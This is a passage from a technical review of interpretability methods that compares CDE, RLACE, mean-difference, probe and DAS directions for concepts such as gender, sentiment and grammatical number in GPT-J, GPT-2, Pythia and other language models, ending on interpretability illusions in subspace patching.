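Fabien Roger introduced CDE on 14 December 2022 in a blog post, *Extracting and Evaluating Causal Direction in LLMs’ Activations*. The post reports preliminary results, and Roger asked readers to suggest further experiments. He thought the data were too weak to prove or disprove that CDE had found a direction that mostly captures gender, even in the main model. But the study shows what the symmetrised KL loss finds when the training pairs are simple and the test sentences are much harder.

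### The setup

Roger ran CDE separately at five layers of GPT-J, patching every token position. The gender directions come from the five simple training patterns described earlier, and the tests use 11 different patterns.

Roger compared CDE with four other ways of getting a direction:

- an ordinary linear probe, trained to tell sentences about women from sentences about men
- the she-minus-he direction, which is the difference between the vectors that the unembedding uses to compute the logits of "she" and "he"
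- the gradient direction, along which a small change to the state most increases the preference for "she" over "he"
- RLACE, the erasure method mentioned earlier

The probe and RLACE learn from labelled states. They treat the state at each position as a separate example and never use the model's output.

### Scoring a patch by one word

CDE trains on whole next-token distributions, but most of the tests look at a single word, such as "pink" after "her favorite color is". Let $p_s$ be the probability of that word in the source run, $p_b$ its probability in the base run and $p'$ its probability in the patched run. The success rate is

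$$S = \frac{\ln p' - \ln p_b}{\ln p_s - \ln p_b}$$

Suppose that "pink" has a probability of 0.01 in the source run, 0.0001 in the base run and 0.001 in the patched run. The patch has multiplied the probability by 10, and the full effect would be to multiply it by 100, so

$$S = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 100} = 0.5$$

With raw probabilities in place of logarithms, the same patch would score only 9%.

Roger clips the success rate to between 0 and 1. If the patch raised "pink" to 0.1, the formula would give 1.5, but the reported score would be 1. The scores therefore can't show whether a CDE direction has a larger effect than the source sentence.

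Unlike the log odds ratio, the success rate does not account for the competing answer, so a patch that only made colour words more likely would raise it somewhat.

### Results on gender

The table gives the results in GPT-J. All the directions come from simple English sentences.

| Test | Answers | CDE | RLACE | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She/He took | her/his | works well | works fairly well | poor |
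| Her/His favorite color is | pink/blue | generalises | generalises | fails |
| Arden loves to dance/fight, but | she/he | generalises | generalises | fails |
| French sentences | French equivalents | generalises | partly generalises | fails |

Roger found that CDE slightly outperformed RLACE. The probe did almost as badly as the she-minus-he direction and the gradient direction, although it was trained on the same concept. As in Tiwari and colleagues' truthfulness experiment, the direction that best allowed a classifier to predict the label was a poor indicator of what the model uses.

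The harder tests make some simple explanations less likely. A direction that only matched "she" with "her" should not affect favourite colours, and one for particular English words should not work in French. Training never contrasted "dance" with "fight", so the direction cannot have memorised the stereotype behind the test about Arden.

The she-minus-he direction worked on simple tests at the last layer, just before the model turns the state into logits, but failed in the middle of the network. This counts against a simple version of the logit lens, a technique that applies the unembedding to intermediate states to read off the model's current guess. If GPT-J gradually refined a guess of "she" along a fixed direction, that direction should also work in earlier layers. Roger concludes that much of the computation happens in directions perpendicular to that direction.

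The states of the test sentences, projected onto the CDE direction, formed several clusters rather than one range of values for women and another for men. Patching can still work with such clusters. Suppose that the values along $d$ are 2 for "she" and 1 for "he" in one kind of sentence, and 0 and −1 in another. No single threshold separates the genders, because 1 means "he" while 0 and 2 mean "she". But each patch copies its value from the matching source sentence, so the value is right in both cases. Roger suggests that the clusters may explain the probe's difficulties. When Roger learned two directions instead of one, two clusters were visible, and a straight line could separate the genders within each.

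### Why RLACE came close

RLACE was the only serious competitor, and it works quite differently. It removes a direction from the states and checks whether a linear classifier can still recover the concept. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set this up as a game between two players. For a single direction, it amounts to

$$\max_{\|d\|=1}\;\min_{\theta}\;\sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\ \theta^\top (h_n - (d^\top h_n)\,d)\big)$$

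Here $y_n$ is the label of state $h_n$ and $\ell$ is the classifier's loss. The classifier $\theta$ is trained to predict gender from what remains after the removal, and $d$ is chosen so that even the best classifier predicts it poorly. Training alternates between updating $\theta$ and updating $d$.

One experiment in the paper shows why removing an ordinary probe's direction is not enough to erase gender information. A linear classifier predicted gender from BERT's representations of short biographies with 99.3% accuracy. Removing the direction of a trained classifier lowered accuracy only to 99.0%, because many other directions also separated the two groups. Removing one RLACE direction lowered it to 52.5%, about the same as always guessing the more common gender. Ravfogel and colleagues had to remove about 100 classifier directions, one after another, to get a similar result.

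The game has a much simpler solution. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the mean states for the two genders. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposes removing the direction of $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, which makes the two means equal. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the means are equal. So if the classifier has an intercept and RLACE may remove only one direction, RLACE's best choice is the difference between the means. In follow-up experiments, Roger found that the mean difference was close to RLACE.

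This also makes the similarity between RLACE and CDE less surprising. If the two sentences in every pair differ only along one direction, the averages differ only along that direction too, so both methods find the same direction even though only CDE uses the model's output.

The practical differences are clearer. Roger reports that RLACE usually takes a few hours with its authors' code, while CDE takes 15 minutes. RLACE's results also varied more between runs. The mean difference is fixed for a given dataset, so this variation probably comes from RLACE's optimiser failing to reach it. Computing the mean difference directly avoids both problems because it requires only one average per class and no training.

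### Politics and false facts

Roger reports that CDE did not work well on the pairs about the colours of Republican and Democratic states, and that the direction had side effects on the gender tests. This may be because the dataset was small or because GPT-J has no clear direction for political orientation, and the experiment doesn't show which. Even a success would have been hard to interpret, because a direction could pass by representing only the colours that Americans associate with the two parties, without representing anything about left-wing or right-wing views.

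The prompts with five true or five false facts worked better. Patching a direction between them partly changed whether GPT-J completed a sixth fact correctly, with only minor side effects on the other concepts. The direction generalised to new examples only when Roger took it from the middle layers, which suggests that it represents something more abstract than swapped words.

Still, calling the result a truth direction isn't justified, because the model could represent the difference between the prompts as "continue the pattern of wrong answers" without any general representation of truth.

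### Removing the direction

CDE trains its direction to do well when patched, so a good patching score is partly expected. A fairer comparison uses an intervention that none of the training runs performed. Roger replaced the component along $d$ with its median value $m$:

$$h' = h + (m - d^\top h)\,d$$

If $d$ carries gender, the model should now respond similarly to "She took" and "He took". The score measures how much of the original gap between the two outputs has closed:

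$$1 - \frac{\text{gap with } d \text{ removed}}{\text{original gap}}$$

Suppose we use log probabilities again, and "her" has a probability of 0.1 after the female sentence and 0.001 after the male one. If the ablation changes these to 0.05 and 0.005, the ratio falls from 100 to 10, which halves its logarithm, so the score is 50%.

CDE also outperformed the other methods on this test. This result is better evidence than its patching score, because the ablation doesn't copy anything from a source sentence. But an ablation can also score high by damaging the model. If it made GPT-J ignore its input, it would close every gap and score 100%.

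Roger therefore checked whether removing the gender direction also closed the gaps in the tests on politics and facts, which it should not. At layer 7, removing RLACE's direction closed slightly more of these gaps than removing CDE's did. In the comments, Roger conceded that an unlucky RLACE run might explain this, and promised to emphasize less the claim that CDE was better.

### Smaller models and other layers

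Roger repeated the experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers, 1,600 dimensions and about a quarter of GPT-J's parameters. CDE worked about as well for gender, but less well for prompts with false facts. The simpler methods, including probes, did better than in GPT-J. The gradient direction was almost as good as RLACE, though it generalised less well.

Roger takes the weaker result on false facts in GPT-2 as a sign that CDE finds concepts the model has and doesn't invent them. Roger's reasoning is that an optimiser able to force any concept onto any model should have succeeded in GPT-2 too. But GPT-2's states have 1,600 dimensions and GPT-J's have 4,096, so a method that did invent directions would also have less room to do so in GPT-2. A control task with arbitrary answers, like the one in CausalGym, would test more directly whether CDE invents concepts.

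The post puts the comparison under a heading claiming that the method scales with model size. Roger later ran the gender tests on models from a suite that ranges from 19 million to 13 billion parameters, and saw no clear trend. Small models generalised to French as well as large ones. Larger test sets might have revealed a trend, but the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-J on one complex concept is weak evidence of one.

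The gradual change in the gender direction from layer to layer can add up. If a direction turned by 4° per layer, always the same way, its cosine similarity would be 0.998 between neighbouring layers but 0.5 between layers 15 apart. In some larger models, Roger also saw abrupt transitions between groups of layers.

At layer 7, a method's success rate was closely related to how similar its direction was to CDE's. Roger treats this as weak evidence that there is only one good direction at that layer. The evidence is weak partly because it comes from only a handful of methods.

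### Roger's three limits

Roger lists three limits of judging directions by patching. One, discussed earlier, is that it requires pairs that isolate the concept and clearly affect the next word. Such pairs can be made for gender, but perhaps not for politics.

Another limit is that a direction can score well while also carrying other information. Roger's control tests reveal this only if the extra information matters for politics or facts, so they would miss a direction that carried both gender and age.

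Finally, success on the chosen tests doesn't guarantee success on other inputs, since the network may compute something different that happens to give the right answers. Even including the French and stereotype tests, there are only 11 handwritten patterns. Filling in a pattern many times reduces noise, but it doesn't show whether the results would hold for a new pattern.

### The later reassessment

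Roger later added a note at the top of the post, writing "I'm less excited about this technique than I was" and giving two reasons.

The first is CDE's poor performance on the automatically edited web pages, where ablating the mean difference still worked reasonably well. The mean difference can be computed from just a label for each text, so even passages where the next word has nothing to do with gender are useful. Swapping errors also tend to average out unless they consistently favour one gender. But CDE requires each source sentence to be a good target for its own base sentence.

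Another possible reason is that the model encodes gender differently across web pages, in which case no single direction would match every source run, however long CDE trained. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) distinguish this cause of failure in new contexts from a direction picking up something that merely correlates with the concept in the training data. Their method fits one direction shared by all contexts and a perpendicular correction for each. On grammatical number, refusal and toxicity, the shared direction transferred to contexts absent from training, and the corrections could improve interventions when the context was known. However, they fit these directions as classifiers, without patching. Roger's experiment can't separate the effect of context-dependent encoding from that of bad pairs.

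The second reason is that ablating the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on benchmarks, which is a setback for using it to make models fairer. The problem isn't specific to CDE. Ravfogel and colleagues removed one RLACE direction from a BERT model fine-tuned to predict people's professions. This reduced linear classifiers' accuracy at detecting gender from 97% to 55%, but the gap between how often the model correctly recognised men's and women's professions fell only from 0.123 to 0.117. They describe the link between the two measures as "not clear cut".

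An edit can also change which pronoun a model is more likely to produce without removing the model's information about gender. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested three existing edits on Llama-2-7B that made words of the target gender more likely than words of the original gender in 81–93% of states. New probes still recovered the original gender with 89–99% accuracy, compared with 78% before the edits. Even if a model's pronouns have changed, its later layers might use some of that information when it answers a question about a nurse or an engineer.

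*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) examines how a model's willingness to answer can distort bias benchmark results. BBQ, a widely used set of questions about stereotypes, includes "cannot be determined" as an option. If removing a direction makes a model choose that option more often, its bias score can improve even if it still favours the same group when it does answer. Inconsistent benchmark results are therefore poor evidence about whether the direction represents gender, but they are a good reason not to rely on the ablation to remove bias.

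Roger's two later experiments don't contradict the original results on handwritten sentences. At some layers of GPT-J, patching one direction transferred much of the difference between male and female sentences, including in French and in sentences with no gendered word. The claim that ordinary probes miss this direction also stands for GPT-J, but is weaker for GPT-2. The case for learning the direction by gradient descent has lost support. CDE's advantage over RLACE was small and possibly due to chance, while the mean difference comes close to RLACE with almost no computation and works better on messy text. CDE may now be most useful for checking methods that need less computation, on concepts where someone can write clean pairs by hand.

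## Learned directions compared with probes and mean differences

Roger compared CDE with four alternatives, mainly in GPT-J and mainly on gender. CausalGym is a much larger comparison, covering 29 grammatical tasks and nine sizes of Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same data in the same order. Arora and colleagues used it to rank seven ways of choosing a direction. They inserted every direction into the same patch, so a difference in score can only come from the direction.

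### Six methods that ignore the output

Only DAS, of the seven methods, uses the model's output. The others compute a direction from the states at one layer and position. Each task has two classes of sentence, such as those with singular and plural subjects. Below, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the mean states of the classes, $\bar h$ is the mean of all the states, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the states within a class.

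| Method | Direction, before scaling to length one | Uses class labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ | yes |
| Linear probe | the weights $a$ in $p(\text{class 1}) = \sigma(a^\top h + b)$ | yes |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$ | yes |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | the unit vector $a$ with the largest $\sum_n (a^\top (h_n - \bar h))^2$ | no |
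| k-means | $c_1 - c_2$, the difference between the centres of two clusters | no |
| Random | a random vector | no |

PCA finds the direction along which the states vary most, and k-means sorts the states into two clusters without using class labels. Both methods therefore find grammatical number only if it is the main way the states differ. At the position of a noun such as "author" or "senators", the states also differ in the noun's meaning.

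LDA gives more weight to directions along which each class varies little, which suits a classifier better than a patch. Suppose the class means differ by $(2, 0.1)$, and the variance within a class is 4 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. LDA gives $(0.5, 10)$, or about $(0.05, 1)$ when scaled to unit length. For a pair with $\Delta = (2, 0.1)$, a patch along this direction moves the first coordinate by about 0.01 instead of 2. If the later layers use the first coordinate, the patch does almost nothing, even though the direction separates the classes well.

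### CausalGym's ranking

The benchmark scores a method by taking the region with the highest average log odds ratio in each layer, then averaging over layers. The table gives the scores, averaged over the 29 tasks, for five of the nine sizes.

| Pythia size | DAS | Probe | Mean difference | k-means | PCA | LDA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
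| 70 million | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 2.19 | 2.15 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 1.4 billion | 9.58 | 3.48 | 3.06 | 2.02 | 1.96 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

These scores are differences in log odds, so the gaps are larger than they look. In the largest model, a score of 9.95 corresponds to multiplying the odds of the source answer by about 21,000, compared with 31 for the probe's 3.42 and 18 for the mean difference's 2.91.

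DAS scores highest at every model size, but its training loss is nearly the same as the benchmark's measure, and it is the only method with access to the answers. The scores alone therefore can't show whether DAS finds a direction the model already uses or one that just makes it produce the right words.

### Forcing arbitrary labels

The control task, with "dog" and "give" as the answers, tests how much a method can force. The sentences still fall into the same two classes, so the probe and the mean difference give exactly the same directions as before. Only DAS can adapt to the new answers. Subtracting the control score from the original score gives the selectivity:

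| Pythia size | DAS | Probe | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 70 million | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 410 million | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.99 | 4.08 | 3.21 |
| 6.9 billion | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS now performs best only in the smallest models. The probe outperforms it in models with 160 million parameters or more, and the mean difference also outperforms it at 1.4 billion.

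These numbers also imply a minimum for DAS's score on the control task. The benchmark subtracts the control score at every region before it picks the best region in a layer, so the selectivity is at least as large as the gap between the original and control scores at the region where DAS originally scored highest. In the largest model, the control score at those regions must therefore average at least $9.95 - 2.48 = 7.47$, which is three quarters of the original score. So DAS can make the model choose between "dog" and "give" almost as effectively as between "he" and "she". The probe's selectivity can be higher than its score because a patch that happens to favour the wrong arbitrary word has a negative control score, and subtracting a negative number raises the result.

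Low selectivity is a reason to ask for further evidence about a DAS direction, but it doesn't prove that the direction is artificial. The control task trains a new direction, so it measures what the method is capable of. DAS might have found the direction that the model really uses for "he" and "she" and still get low selectivity, if it could also find a different direction for "dog" and "give".

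DAS can find effects even in an untrained network. Arora and colleagues followed two tasks through the training of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and DAS had an effect at every checkpoint, including the one with random initial weights. A network with random weights has learned no grammar, but different words still produce different states in it, and changing those states still changes its logits. As the gradient formula showed, training a direction requires only these two properties.

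The pattern of effects across a sentence is more informative than their size. In a sentence that begins "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the model needs information from "No" to continue with "any". Arora and colleagues found that this information moves to "that" in an early layer, to "has" in the middle layers and to the main verb in later ones. DAS and the probe largely identified the same regions as important. Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped the effects again with whole-state patching, which involves no learning, and the strongest effects followed the same path: at "No" up to layer 3, "that" at layer 4, "has" up to layer 8, and the main verb from layer 9.

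This path changed during training. After 1,000 steps, the model moved the information more or less directly to the end of the sentence. The stop at "has" appeared by step 2,000 and the stop at "that" by step 3,000.

### The swapped positions in the code

The published ranking also comes from the released code, which mistakenly swaps the base and source positions, as described earlier. The swap matters on 19 of the 29 tasks. For example, when the source sentence is longer than the base sentence, the code can read the padding after the base sentence instead of the intended word. This harms the probe and the mean difference directly, because the code fits them to the states it reads.

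The published scores show signs of the problem. Depending on model size, the mean difference has a median score of 96–100% of whole-state patching's on the ten unaffected tasks, but only 54–71% on the other 19. However, the ten unaffected tasks all involve either words like "any" and "ever" or questions with a missing object, so the type of task could have explained the gap.

Tanyel and Ayvaz's corrected re-run, in which the mean difference almost matched whole-state patching, points to the code instead. As released, the code reproduced the published scores almost exactly at the three sizes for which the original weights were still available. With the correction, the other methods compared with whole-state patching as follows on the 19 tasks:

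- The probes reached 96–100%.
- PCA and k-means stayed at 12–36%.
- DAS, trained again, scored 1.9–3.7 times as much as whole-state patching and still came first on every task.

With the correction, DAS still ranks first, but the probe's lead over the mean difference mostly disappears. The mean difference, which needs no training, now transfers nearly as much as copying the whole state. A learned direction therefore has little to add on these tasks, and a later section explains why DAS still scores so far above the whole state. The published selectivities come from the same code, so the correction would probably raise the selectivity of the probe and the mean difference too. Even in the published figures, whole-state patching is at least as selective as DAS on the median task in all but the two smallest models.

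### A sentiment direction that scored 109.8%

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, compared DAS with logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and k-means. They fitted each direction to the states at the adjective in templated film reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". For DAS, they used the logit difference as the loss. They tested each direction on templated reviews with new adjectives and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of real one-sentence film reviews.

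A score of 100% means that the patch reversed the preference between positive and negative words without changing its size. The table gives the best layer for each method in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia.

| Method | Template reviews | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DAS, one direction | 109.8% | 47.0% |
| DAS, three directions | 110.2% | 35.9% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 30.8% |
| k-means | 67.2% | 22.1% |
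| Random direction | 0.4% | 0.1% |

K-means does surprisingly well without any labels, probably because positive and negative adjectives differ mainly in sentiment. Adding DAS directions doesn't help on the template and makes results worse on real reviews, which looks like overfitting to the template.

Tigges and colleagues found that the directions from all three methods had very high cosine similarity in a larger Pythia, and described them as noisy approximations of one direction. Directions this similar can still have very different scores, so high cosine similarity is weak evidence that two directions will behave alike. To a first approximation, the effect of a patch is proportional to the cosine between $d$ and $\Delta$ times the cosine between $d$ and the direction to which the output responds. Suppose $\Delta$ is 80° from the direction to which the output responds. A patch along $\Delta$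 then has an effect proportional to $1 \times 0.174$. If we turn $d$ by 10° towards the other direction, this becomes $0.985 \times 0.342 = 0.337$, nearly twice as much, although the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.985.

The score above 100% proved fragile. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the original code on seven models with three random starts each. They found that the published number comes from patching every position in a layer, where copying the whole state gives exactly 100%. The code trains the direction only at the adjective, so training never optimised the score in the table.

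| Model | DAS score in the re-run | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 114.7% | 85.0–137.4% |
| Pythia, 410 million | 198.8% | 91.9–271.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 83.2% | 62.1–102.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.0% | 69.5–87.3% |

The intervals account for the selection of the best layer, and they are wide because there are few test prompts. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the interval includes both 100% and the published 109.8%. No model's interval lies entirely above 100%, although the interval for the 410-million-parameter Pythia would if it were not corrected for small samples. The lead over logistic regression seems better supported, since logistic regression's 71.1% lies below the interval for the same model, but a proper comparison would also need an interval for logistic regression.

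### Grammar across languages

Despite these problems, DAS is still commonly used to test hypotheses about language models. The more convincing applications compare different directions or different tasks, because a method's general ability to force answers can't easily explain differences between them.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* examines whether models process a construction in the same way across languages. It covers number agreement, pronoun gender and questions with a missing object, using 15 languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. The researchers trained one direction for each layer and position in one language, then patched along it in the others. For example, they tested whether a direction that switches between "is" and "are" in English also switches between "è" and "sono" in Italian.

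Directions learned in English usually worked in other languages too, and their effects there were significantly larger than on two kinds of control data. Transfer was weaker between languages that were grammatically further apart, and this relationship was significant at all nine positions that the researchers analysed. If a direction merely forced English words, there would be no obvious reason for it to work in Bulgarian, or to work better in more similar languages. The transfer is therefore stronger evidence than a high score in English that the directions do more than this.

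One of the controls pairs the original sentences with unrelated answers such as "dog" and "run". The researchers only evaluated the finished direction on these answers, whereas CausalGym trains a new direction on them. Their control therefore shows that the direction doesn't affect unrelated words, but not how easily training could have found a direction for any pair of words.

In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) used a stricter control. At every site, they also trained a direction on the same sentences with the answers flipped, and subtracted its score. They learned directions from simple questions like "I saw what she got" and tested them on 33 types of two-verb sentences. The directions had more effect in sentences where the model more readily accepted the missing object, such as "I know what she looked down and saw", than in awkward ones such as "I know what she hates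 art and loves".

### Which pronoun the model copies

DAS can also compare several explanations of a model's mistakes. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used texts in which a technician goes by "they", a customer goes by "she", and the model has to choose the technician's pronoun in a final sentence. The answer should be "they" if the model tracks who uses which pronoun, "she" if it repeats the latest pronoun, and "he" if it follows a stereotype about technicians.

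The researchers built a dataset of 14,400 examples for each explanation and trained Boundless DAS subspaces on six models. They scored each subspace by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches that produce the predicted answer. The subspace for the latest pronoun scored 0.70–0.89 on the dataset designed to isolate it. The subspace for remembering the technician's own pronoun scored 0.52–0.93, and the one for the stereotype scored 0.38–0.95.

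In Qwen2.5-7B, the subspaces for all three explanations scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on all three datasets, so the scores don't distinguish the explanations. Trinley and colleagues therefore also froze subspaces learned for each explanation and tested them on every dataset. In Gemma-2-9B, the subspace for the latest pronoun scored 0.99 on its own dataset and only 0.12 and 0.00 on the other two. The other two explanations were much harder to separate, and the researchers conclude that the subspaces for those explanations overlap.

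Trinley and colleagues then predicted each model's choices from a weighted combination of the three explanations, this time using whole-state patches. The predicted and actual probabilities had a similarity of 0.915–0.995, where 1 means identical. But using only the technician's own pronoun gave 0.70–0.98, so a high similarity is fairly easy to reach. Comparing the combinations with each other is more useful, and it shows that leaving out the technician's own pronoun often made little difference. In one model, leaving it out improved the fit from 0.953 to 0.975.

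### How models compare 110 cm with 1.2 m

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested whether models convert two lengths to a common scale before comparing them, or compare the numbers and units separately and combine the results. Both procedures would answer ordinary questions correctly, so the researchers used counterfactuals for which the two procedures give different answers.

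Suppose one source question compares 110 cm with 1.2 m, and another compares 3 km with 50 m. If the model stores a difference between the numbers and a difference between the units, we can take the number difference from the first question and the unit difference from the second. Both favour the quantity on the left, so the patched answer should be "left". If the model stores two lengths on a common scale, we can take the left length from the first question (1.1 m) and the right length from the second (50 m), and the patched answer should be "right".

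Sasaki and colleagues trained separate subspaces for each hypothesis, with a total of 1,024 dimensions per hypothesis. In Qwen3-4B, the separate-differences hypothesis had the highest accuracy at every layer they report, measured at the last token of the second unit. The common-scale hypothesis was less accurate but still above the 50% expected by chance. Extra flexibility can't easily explain this ranking because every hypothesis had the same number of dimensions, though some hypotheses may still be easier to force on a model than others.

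A test without any patching supports the same conclusion. For close comparisons, which number is larger and which unit is larger together explained 76% of the variation in the model's preference, while the true difference between the lengths explained 2%. This also makes it less likely that the result is an artifact of DAS.

### Does a direction that patches well also steer or ablate well?

Besides patching along a direction, researchers often want to ablate it or use it for steering, which adds a fixed multiple of the direction to the state to change the model's behaviour. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied patching, steering and erasure to one concept, whether an answer is correct, using pairs of right and wrong answers to questions that invite common misconceptions.

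| Intervention | Main result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Steering along a probe's direction | the error rate of Qwen2-7B went from 61% to 52% between the two extremes | this direction affects the answers |
| Erasure with RLACE | a classifier's ability to detect correct answers fell to chance in five models | detection depends on the erased direction |
| DAS with 1 to 32 dimensions | the score peaked at 1–5 dimensions in five models | a few dimensions are enough |

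Steering along random or perpendicular directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point, so the steering effect is specific to the probe's direction. Cho and colleagues point out that neither steering nor erasure shows how many dimensions the model uses. Steering along one direction can work even when the model uses eight, and removing one direction can be enough to make a linear classifier fail.

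They treat DAS as the only method of the three that limits the number of dimensions. But a 32-dimensional subspace can contain the best 5-dimensional one, so the lower scores at 32 dimensions in four of the five models probably come from overfitting. The drops were also small, for example from 0.927 to 0.906 in Mistral-7B. The results show that a few dimensions are enough for the best score, but not that the model uses only a few.

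The study also used a different direction for each intervention, so it doesn't directly test whether a direction that works for one works for another. Some simple algebra gives an idea of what to expect. Let $w$ be the gradient of the log odds $z$ with respect to the state. Moving the state a short distance along $d$ changes $z$ by about $w^\top d$ times that distance, so the effects are roughly

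$$\text{patching: } (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

$$\text{steering: } (w^\top d)\,\alpha$$

$$\text{ablation: } (w^\top d)(m - d^\top h)$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen steering strength and $m$ the fixed value that replaces the component along $d$.

A direction patches well only if the inputs differ along it and the output responds to changes along it. Steering requires only the response, so a direction that steers well may patch badly. Under this approximation, the best steering direction is $w$ itself, even if ordinary inputs barely differ along it. A direction that patches well should also steer to some extent.

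Ablation is more closely related to patching. Let $e$ be the effect of the patch on $z$. If we ablate $d$ in both the base and the source run, $m$ cancels and the gap between their log odds shrinks from $T$ to about $T - e$. With $T = 5$, a direction with a patching effect of 3 leaves a gap of 2, while one with an effect of 10 leaves a gap of −5, so ablating it would reverse the model's preference instead of removing it. For concept removal, an effect close to $T$ is therefore better than the largest possible effect. This favours the mean difference over DAS with cross-entropy, at least where the output responds roughly linearly.

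The available results loosely fit this picture. On Roger's handwritten sentences, CDE did best at both patching and ablation. Tigges and colleagues found that ablating a sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy on real reviews from 100% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Both chose the direction using short, simple sentences, and Roger's later experiments on web text show that ablation can work much worse on other text.

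### Finding the inputs where a direction fails

Many of the accuracies above lie between chance and 100%. A score of 0.78 could mean that a subspace works fairly well everywhere, or that it works perfectly on some inputs and fails on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, introduced a method in May 2026 for telling these cases apart:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
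2. Learn a candidate subspace, for example with DAS.
3. Patch between pairs of inputs in both directions. Connect two inputs if both patches give the predicted answer, and look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

A test of the method used GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between tokens, each true half the time. DAS found a subspace in layer 7 that seemed to carry the final answer, with an accuracy of about 0.78. The method split the inputs into two groups according to whether "A and B" was true. Patches worked well within each group but often failed between them.

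We should expect this result if the subspace carries only C. A patch then replaces C and leaves the base input's value of "A and B" in place. If the source's C is true, the answer is true either way, so the patch looks correct. If the source's C is false, the patch fails whenever the two inputs differ in "A and B". That value is true a quarter of the time, so two random inputs differ with probability $2 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac38$. The overall failure rate would be $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac38 \approx 0.19$, for an accuracy of 0.81, which is close to the observed value.

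Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the hypothesis as a separate variable. DAS found an almost perfect subspace for it in layer 7 and a weaker one in layer 5. When they applied DAS again to the weaker subspace, they found that A was another intermediate variable. They had recovered the steps of the model's calculation starting from only the final answer.

The method needs many patches, since comparing every pair among 500 inputs takes about 250,000. It may also find a group of inputs on which a poor hypothesis happens to work. The classifier in step 4 guards against this, because it should be hard to predict which new inputs belong to an accidental group. A group that the classifier can predict but nobody can describe would be harder to judge. In the logic task, the researchers knew the formula, so they could recognise "A and B".

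## Patches that act through pathways the model does not normally use

A direction can pass on every test input and still work through a pathway the model does not normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda examine how training can combine two unrelated directions into one that patches well.

A patch can change the model's answer by mixing two directions that have little or no effect when patched separately. The first is a disconnected direction. Inputs differ along it, but no later part of the model uses it, so changing the state along it never affects the output. The second is a dormant direction. Changing the state along it would affect the output, but ordinary inputs hardly differ along it, so patching it alone does almost nothing.

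Let $d_1$ be a disconnected direction and $d_2$ a dormant one, perpendicular to each other and both of length one. Any mixture of length one has the form

$$d = \cos\alpha\; d_1 + \sin\alpha\; d_2$$

The two states don't differ along $d_2$, so $d^\top\Delta = \cos\alpha\,(d_1^\top\Delta)$. The patch adds this amount of $d$ to the base state, which moves the state along $d_2$ by

$$\cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha\,(d_1^\top\Delta)$$

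This is zero for either direction alone and largest at 45°, where $d$ mixes the two equally and the product of cosine and sine is one half. The patch then moves the activation along the dormant direction by half of the difference along the disconnected one, a movement that neither input produces. As in the earlier two-coordinate example, the best direction lies halfway between $\Delta$ and the direction the output responds to, but here those are perpendicular.

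Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it in a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the hidden units are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns $x$. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching the third unit gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as it should. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and also an output of 5, since $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. But the third unit still holds the base value of 1, and the other 4 in the output comes from the second unit, which is zero for every real input.

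### Name position in GPT-2

The main experiment uses GPT-2 small and indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes a sentence about John and Mary with the name that isn't repeated. Earlier research traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 detect whether the repeated name came first or second and write this to the residual stream at the last token. Name mover heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal, attend to the other name and copy it to the output. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads but seems to contribute almost nothing.

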